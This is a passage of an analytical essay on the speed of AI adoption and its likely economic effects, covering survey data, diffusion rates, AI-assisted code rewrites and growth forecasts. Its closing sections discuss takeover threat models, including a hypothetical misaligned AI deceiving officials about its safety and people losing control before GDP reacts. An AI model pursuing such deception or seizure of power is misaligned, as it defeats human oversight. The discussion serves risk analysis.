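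The 15- and 40-year lags also measure how long a technology takes to reach the average country, not how long it takes to transform the economy. AI has already reached most countries. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and about 25 percent a month later. By the measure behind the 15-year figure, AI's lag was therefore very short, and adding 15 years to 2022 does not predict when AI will transform the economy.

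### How many people and firms use AI

The most detailed American figures on individuals' use of generative AI come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who regularly survey adults aged 18 to 64. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* reported that 54.6 percent used it, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. By August 2026 the share was 60.8 percent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results.

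Fewer people use it for work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series also by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows the share of workers using it for their jobs rising from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is lower, at 40.5 percent. One reading isn't enough to tell whether use has really fallen, and the series also dipped by two points in late 2024 before rising again.

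Other surveys found different levels of AI use. In a study by Gallup and two partners, 28 percent of American employees said they used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57 percent of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, but only 4.5 percent said that anyone had used it instead of hiring a person (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, 2026).

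For firms, the main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to more than 17 percent. The new wording caused the jump, so plotting the two series as one line would wrongly show adoption nearly doubling in a few weeks.

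Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. After an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

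Short runs of these data can mislead even when the question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison's update a year later showed that use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, but most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special supplement to the Census survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the share was 32 percent. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it was 50 to 60 percent.

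Other samples give higher figures. More than half of the business customers of Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, paid for AI in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, in *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), warned that Ramp's customers may be quicker than most to adopt new technology. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), 69 percent of the firms were actively using AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe and among European countries, so the American figures do not apply to Europe.

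Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption a few months ahead. In early 2025, about 9 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey expected to be using AI six months later. The actual rate at mid-year matched that forecast, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). For the first half of 2026, more than 20 percent expected to use AI, and 21.7 percent were using it in late June.

### How much they use it

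Counts of users leave out intensity of use. The share of all work hours in which people use AI captures some of it, and that share has two parts:

*share of work hours with AI = share of workers who use it × share of those workers' hours in which they use it*

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of all work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in the second half of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, based on Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. Since 45.2 percent of workers were using AI by then, the average user used it for about 14 percent of working time, or five and a half hours of a forty-hour week. The same calculation gives 12 or 13 percent for 2024, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. Early users may still have increased their own hours, if newcomers use AI less and lower the average.

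In August 2026, workers used AI for 5.3 percent of their work hours and estimated that it saved them 2.1 percent of all hours. Executives seem to use AI less. More than two thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Hours of use don't measure how much AI does in each hour. A worker might spend one minute giving an AI agent a task that takes it all afternoon. AI companies measure use in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its token volume grew fifty-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled at most in that time, so Epoch AI estimates tokens per user may have grown as much as twenty-fold. Some of that growth could have come from longer answers to the same kinds of requests. Intensity of use probably grew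 more than hours per user, which were nearly flat, and less than tokens per user, though the two measures cover different years and groups of people.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues gave workers a list of the main tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used generative AI for. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it.

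Chat logs from AI companies are another source of evidence. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has sorted a large number of chats by the work task they seem to serve, and researchers have done the same for OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Bick and colleagues compared these three datasets with their own survey and found little agreement, with no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. The software that sorts the chats usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it puts too many chats under generic headings. It classed more than 15 percent of ChatGPT chats as editing documents, which is a listed task only in occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Chat logs are useful for seeing what people ask a chatbot to do, but they cannot show what share of accountants or nurses use one, because people who never use the chatbot leave no logs.

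### Is AI spreading at record speed?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that AI had probably spread faster than almost any technology in history. In its data on American households, electricity took around four decades to reach 70 percent of homes, and the telephone took about six. Among technologies that reached 70 percent, the time to do so fell from about 40 years for those introduced around 1900 to about 17 years for those introduced around 2000. The time to reach the first 10 percent hardly changed. If these trends held, a technology introduced in 2022 would take eight years to reach 10 percent and ten and a half to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10 percent of Americans, and about six more months to reach 30 percent.

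The comparison is rough because it sets individuals using a free website against households buying appliances. It also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI considered starting with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which would add about two years and still leave AI well ahead of the trend. Starting with the first language models would make diffusion appear to take decades, but Epoch AI thinks models from before about 2020 were too poor to count as the same technology.

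Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reject claims that AI is spreading at record speed. Companies can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once, which Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment. They judge AI's spread instead by how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023.

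They especially criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known products. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a person's friends have joined, so they start slowly. Spotify was at first open by invitation only, and Netflix began with few films and required a subscription. Threads, a social network that Meta launched to its existing Instagram users, grew about as fast as ChatGPT and then disappointed. Sign-ups in the first two months mostly measure curiosity, and people have not yet had time to change how they work.

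These are good reasons to ignore the chart, but later figures are stronger evidence that AI is spreading quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after the first rush, with users only doubling over the following year. Growth then picked up again, and Epoch AI's figures show users rising from 110 million in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. Comparing generative AI with the personal computer also avoids most of the objections to the chart, because both are general tools that people use at work. According to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Part of that lead exists because employers had to buy a computer for each worker, while anyone who already has a computer can open a chatbot.

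The logistic curve from the history of electrification is another check. Its rate of spread, *r*, is the yearly increase in the natural log of the odds of adoption, and a technology takes about 4.4 ÷ *r* years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption.

| Measure | Start | End | *r* per year | Years from 10% to 90% at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of drive capacity, US factories | 5% (1899) | 50% (1919) | 0.15 | 30 |
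| US workers using generative AI for work | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) | 0.29 | 15 |
| The same, ending with the August 2026 reading | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 40.5% (August 2026) | 0.16 | 28 |
| US firms using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 0.50 | 9 |

Firms are adopting AI more than three times as fast as factories switched their machinery to electric motors. The Census Bureau's older, narrower question gives almost the same rate for 2023 to 2025, which makes this result more believable. If that rate continued, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028. For workers, the comparison depends on a single survey. AI is spreading twice as fast as motors did if we use the spring reading, but barely faster if we use the August one.

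The motors' figure measures how much of the machinery ran on electricity, so its closest parallel for AI is the share of work hours. That share has grown about one to two times as fast as the motors' share, again depending on the August reading. Nobody knows whether either AI series will follow a logistic curve, or whether it will level off well below 100 percent.

AI is therefore spreading faster than earlier general-purpose technologies if we count the people and firms that have started using it, but the lead is smaller, and may not exist, if we measure how much of their work they do with it. Most of the dispute comes from the two sides measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

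Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence of light use is already out of date. "Thinking" models work through a problem in writing before they answer and are much better at difficult questions. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and they write that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. The earlier figure was low partly because users had to select a thinking model themselves.

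Newer evidence still supports their broader point about light use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI not very intensively or not at all. The GPT-5 episode shows, though, that light use can sometimes change quickly. OpenAI got far more people to use its better models by updating its software, whereas a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors often had to put up a new building.

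## Do the causes of past delays apply to AI?

A past technology's slow spread is a good guide to AI only if the causes of the delay still apply. The productivity surge from electricity came forty years after the first power stations. If AI faces the obstacles that slowed electricity, it is reasonable to expect decades of warning, but if it avoids most of them, that forty-year delay is poor evidence about AI.

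### Four stages and their speed limits

The best-known argument that AI will face the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will have to adapt to it, and will do so about as slowly as they did before. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

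Their case rests on dividing progress into four stages. Narayanan's slides give each stage its own speed limits and its own measure of progress:

| Stage | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others | Benchmarks |
| Product development | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell | Trials with professionals |
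| Early adoption | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

Product development and adoption also delay each other. Developers need real users to discover a product's faults, but users hold back until the faults are fixed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, avoided this delay by playing against itself, and learned chess in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect more realistic data. This took more than two decades because companies could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on a large scale.

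In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on what AI can do come from outside the AI, so better AI can't remove them. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier technologies had already made fast. Suppose getting a building permit takes 30 days, 3 for the architect's drawings and 27 for the city's review. An AI that produced the drawings instantly would shorten the wait by 10 percent, and no improvement in its drawings could shorten it further.

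The example assumes that the city's review stays as it is. If the city used AI too, the 27 days might also shrink, and the bottleneck would not lie outside AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Infrastructure and old equipment

Narayanan and Kapoor concede most on infrastructure. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait for computers to get cheaper, connections to get faster and websites to appear. Today a new AI capability can reach anyone with a browser on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly, because access is one step among many. That may be fair if AI is compared with the internet in its later years, but it seems to understate the difference from steam and electricity, which needed railways and power networks.

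AI still needs data centres, but these take less time to build than railways did. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), assumes that investors can finance computing equipment on a world market and build it in a year or two.

AI is harder to adopt for physical work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. But its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, still accepts that AI will meet more barriers in industry, where firms may need robots and refitted factories. Factory owners whose old machines still work have the same reason to keep them as steam plant owners had in 1900.

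In offices, much of the old equipment is software. Paul David, who compared the computer with the dynamo, remarked that information structures do not wear out. When a factory building decays, its owner has a chance to choose a better layout, but an accounting program from 1995 can run indefinitely. On this view, offices should replace their old systems even more slowly than factories did, because nothing forces them to. However, AI, unlike the electric motor, may be able to do part of the replacement itself.

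### The software rewrites of 2026

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to convert its 535,496 lines by hand. They could not have fixed bugs or added features during that year, so the realistic alternative was to keep repairing the old code, as David's remark would lead us to expect.

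Instead, one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude, which did the job in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide to the translation, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others checked the translation for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Further rounds of fixes followed until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests.

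The new version removed 128 bugs that were in the old one and introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a model the company had not yet released, so an ordinary firm could not have done quite the same thing in May.

GitHub's rewrite was larger and took longer. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of tokens (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). Toub writes in GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), that the company could not have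 afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents.

*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved a product from Python to Rust while it was in use. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of the web browser Ladybird, who used AI to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, a job that would have taken months by hand. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and steered the AI with hundreds of small prompts.

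These rewrites are good evidence against one part of the case for slow change. Software still doesn't wear out, but replacing it has become so much cheaper that owners can now do so anyway. The rewrites also show that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest is out of date.

These code translations are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because in each case programmers could check by machine whether the new code did the same as the old. Bun's tests make more than a million such checks, and they are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on both versions. The Ladybird developer required the output to be identical down to the last byte. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate a 648,000-line coding agent from Rust to Python, and used public benchmarks to guide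 the improvements. An insurance company whose staff keep half the rules for settling claims in their heads has no comparable test, and someone would have to find out what the rules are before creating one.

The rewrites also kept the design of the old programs. Sumner wanted Bun to have the same architecture and features as before, and the result runs 2 to 5 percent faster. The Taftville mill similarly replaced its steam engine with a motor and kept everything else as it was.

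### Redesigning work

Of the causes of delay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on the need to redesign work. They expect firms to work out new arrangements by experiment, as factory owners did with electricity. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so AI developers can't simply collect it as training data. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own trial and error, and privacy rules can stop them from sharing what they learn.

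The AI Futures Project replies that AI fits into existing work. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, without redesigning the firm. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. The American Medical Association's survey found far fewer doctors asking a chatbot about a diagnosis, so the surveys don't settle how heavily doctors rely on chatbots for clinical decisions.

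A stronger argument for the AI Futures Project's side comes from comparing energy and labour costs. Even cutting a factory's energy bill by a quarter hardly reduced its total costs. But labour earns about 60 percent of national income in Korinek and colleagues' model. A firm that spends that share of its costs on labour would save 15 percent overall by cutting its labour bill by a quarter, even if it reorganised nothing. Replacing a worker with AI could therefore pay for itself without other changes to the firm, unlike installing a motor in a factory.

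This works only if AI can do the whole job, or if the firm can divide the job cleanly. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan points out in his slides that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, a firm might still need the worker even when an AI system equals that worker on every listed task.

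New firms could avoid the problem, as new factories did with electricity, because a company that starts with AI has no old habits to change. It might even have no employees. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to run a small online business without any employees. Nineteen percent said it already could, and 52 percent expected it by 2030, though these answers are evidence only of what people expect. But a new firm still has to win customers from established ones, and in medicine, banking or aviation it first needs a licence. I expect new firms to shorten the lag most in industries where starting a business takes little more than a website.

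### Learning to use AI

Users must learn which tasks to hand over to AI, and the AI must learn to do tasks that it can't practise safely in a simulation. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra sums up why real-world practice is slow: developers have to wait for data to come in, and people may not want a system tested on them while its bugs are still being fixed.

The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some in ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns much less from each hour of experience than a person does, and this could improve. ChatGPT also has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from, far more experience than any person gets.

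This is a good answer for what the AI has to learn, although it depends on an improvement that might be slow to come. It helps less with what users have to learn. A manager who doesn't know which parts of a department's work to give to AI isn't helped much by an AI that learns quickly. Some sellers help their customers with this. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work directly with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide. The Detroit Edison Company's free loans of motors served the same purpose. Such help speeds up learning, but the need for it suggests that customers can't yet easily work out how to use the product on their own.

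### Regulation and liability

Regulation did little to delay steam and electricity, and at one point state regulation helped electricity spread. It may be a larger obstacle for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

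Safety is a major reason for delay. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Regulators try to catch such failures before they hurt anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Doctors who rely on a tool's bad advice can also face malpractice suits.

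The AI Futures Project argues that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by typing in a question. The group also points to the social network X, which briefly withdrew its chatbot Grok after an updated version called itself "MechaHitler". X then put it back, and millions of people kept using it.

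Which users matter depends on the event we want warning of. Cautious users hold back economic growth, because GDP adds up everybody's output and a few bold hospitals can't raise national productivity by much. They hold it back less if bolder competitors take their customers, but a licensing rule stops the bolder competitors too. For irreversible harm, one reckless user could be enough. The AI Futures Project cares most about early adoption by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. All three face little regulation and could use AI to speed up AI research.

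### How the assumptions change growth forecasts

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity have to put numbers on these disagreements. Daron Acemoglu did so in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year with a very different result. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs side by side. In words, the formula is:

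*TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs*

A saving matters in proportion to the size of the activity where it occurs. If AI cuts the cost of a task by a fifth and that task makes up 1 percent of the economy, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
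|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply to a factor of ten. The adoption input, which most closely reflects diffusion, accounts for a little over a factor of two. If firms used AI for every task in Acemoglu's 20 percent, the gain would still be only 2.9 percent over ten years, less than half of what Aghion and Bunel expect. Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he assumes that AI can do relatively little, so faster diffusion alone would not bring it close to theirs.

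The formula covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and any research that AI speeds up. Even with Aghion and Bunel's inputs and full adoption, it gives about 14 percent over a decade, far from explosive economic growth.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by analogy. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in the 1920s, it would add about 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. If it matched computing around 2000, it would add about 0.8. Their estimate uses the size of the earlier surges but leaves out the delays that preceded them. Applying the history literally would also require deciding whether AI is now where electricity was in the 1920s or where it was in the 1890s, decades before its surge.

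### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use a similar calculation in a larger model of the American economy that projects AI's effects up to 2030. They describe three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Without AI, GDP in the model would grow by 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
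| Share of those tasks done with AI in 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when technology improves. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. This increase depends on how readily investors supply capital. If a given rise in returns drew in only a third as much capital as Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent.

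All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI doing 10 percent of the work it could do. The logistic formula from the history of electrification implies that AI would then have to spread at a yearly rate *r* of about 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. The rate was about 0.15 for electric motors in American factories, and it has lately been about 0.50 for the share of American firms using AI. The extreme scenario thus requires work to move to AI about 1.5 times as fast as firms are now adopting it, even though a firm counts as an adopter from its first use.

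If AI spread only as fast as the motors did, by 2030 it would be doing 16 percent of the work it could do. With the extreme scenario's other inputs, the simple formula would then give a TFP gain of about 4 percent instead of 14, close to the result of the substantial scenario. The gain would be even smaller, about 2 percent, if AI were only as capable as in the modest scenario but did 60 percent of the work it could do, as in the extreme scenario. Very rapid growth requires both high capability and rapid diffusion, so slow diffusion would delay it.

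The model's scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so there would be little early notice of which one is under way. Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to be revealing, but warn that unrelated economic shocks could hide the first signs (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Would rapid diffusion bring double-digit growth?

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of five conditions:

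- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

Only the first condition is mainly about diffusion. The condition on spending would matter even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. When something becomes very cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the things that remain expensive come to make up most of the economy. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. At the level of substitutability they use, making 30 percent of tasks free would roughly double what the economy can produce from the same resources. This gain would happen once, and the growth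 rate would depend on how many years it took.

Moll and Imas recommend starting from such levels and working back to growth rates. For income to double in 15 years, it must grow by an average of 4.7 percent a year. The economy grew that fast in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and would have to sustain that rate for 15 years. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent for the next ten. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

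The list of conditions may be too strict. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research, because physical tasks still limit the pace of research in their model. A year or two of double-digit growth might therefore be possible without the last condition, although sustaining it for decades would be much harder.

Many of the boldest forecasts come from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30 percent and more. But economists have supplied models in which such growth is possible, and Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules it out. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can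 do the workers' jobs as well, that limit disappears, and output can grow as fast as the stock of machines:

*growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation*

Suppose an economy invests 30 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and has capital worth 3.5 years of output. It then grows by 0.30 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or about 3.6 percent a year. If AI made each unit of capital three times as productive, growth would be about 21 percent. This calculation assumes that machines can replace workers in everything, including building more machines.

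Korinek also developed a 2026 model with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden in which automated research leads to explosive growth. The scenarios paper omits some of the feedback between research and automation that drives that result, and describes its own estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound. A RAND simulation compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Yearly GDP growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement. RAND treats this as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that such systems are safe and that firms deploy them successfully.

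These economists mostly argue that very fast growth is possible, not that it will happen. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if they are badly wrong about 4 to 5 percent.

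## Could transformative AI arrive before the economy shows it?

Moll and Imas could win their bet on growth even if people had already lost control of the most capable AI systems by 2033. GDP measures what an economy produces, and AI could change who holds power long before it changes output much. Under Cotra's definition, transformative AI exists as soon as the software does, so its arrival before the economy shows it is almost a matter of wording. It is harder to establish whether irreversible consequences could also come before the growth.

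### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that transformative AI could arrive before the economy shows it. On this account, the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This would probably be a period rather than a single day. It could come when a dangerous system finishes training, well before the system does visible damage, or even earlier if weaker systems have already put events on a bad course.

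Faster growth would be an effect of new AI capabilities, and so would a point of no return. Each date is therefore the sum of two parts:

*date of faster growth = date of the capabilities that growth requires + time to deploy them*

*point of no return = date of the capabilities that it requires + time for them to take effect*

The point of no return for AI could come years before or after AI's effects show up in GDP, and Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to coincide. His 2020 essay claims only that GDP is a loose guide, but in a later review of it he wrote that the point of no return will probably come first.

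Several of Kokotajlo's reasons concern cost and time. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that replaces millions of workers has to cost less than their wages, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single AI that was a very good strategist. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that many wars last much longer, but his argument requires only that some routes to power be quicker than an industrial boom.

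An AI with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that its safety measures work and that its critics are paranoid. Many respected people would already be saying both. Causing a catastrophe is also easier than speeding up economic growth. By Kokotajlo's count, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe in 2020, but none could make the world economy grow much faster.

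The historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thinks it was already too late for anyone else to change the outcome easily. World output still roughly followed its ancient trend, and growth picked up only around 1850. Christiano once compared the arrival of advanced AI to the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

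This is one case, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. It shows that power can shift before world output does, but because the conquerors were people with ordinary human aims, it doesn't show that AI would cause such a shift.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between AI capability and its economic effect. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the 69-year gap isn't a precise estimate of deployment time. Still, few of these researchers can have expected such machines to affect the economy immediately.

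### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who has led AI safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, proposed a test for whether the transition to very powerful AI is slow, which Tom Davidson quotes in the *Takeoff speeds report*. A four-year interval in which world output doubles must end before the first one-year interval in which it doubles begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

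Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. If the transition passes the test, the world will therefore see several years of growth far beyond anything in the modern record before growth becomes explosive.

Christiano expected a slow transition because weaker versions of a technology are usually easier to build and come first. If a weaker AI is almost as useful as a stronger one, it should already have transformed the economy by the time the stronger one arrives. Kokotajlo later asked him about the point of no return and reported that he still expected growth to speed up before it, partly because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of products. They could therefore deploy one generation widely before they had a substantially better one.

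World output has usually sped up by stages. Davidson compared how long successive doublings took:

| Period | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 1100–1913 | Between a third and a half as long |
| Since 1913 | More than half as long, and in one case longer |

AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether any past acceleration would have failed a scaled version of Christiano's test and found that one plausibly would have, around the agricultural revolution. Davidson's best guess for AI is that a couple of doublings will each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, with a chance of more than 20 percent that a doubling takes less than an eighth as long. If world output now doubles every 20 years, growth would in that case jump from 3.5 percent a year to more than 30 percent with no long stage in between.

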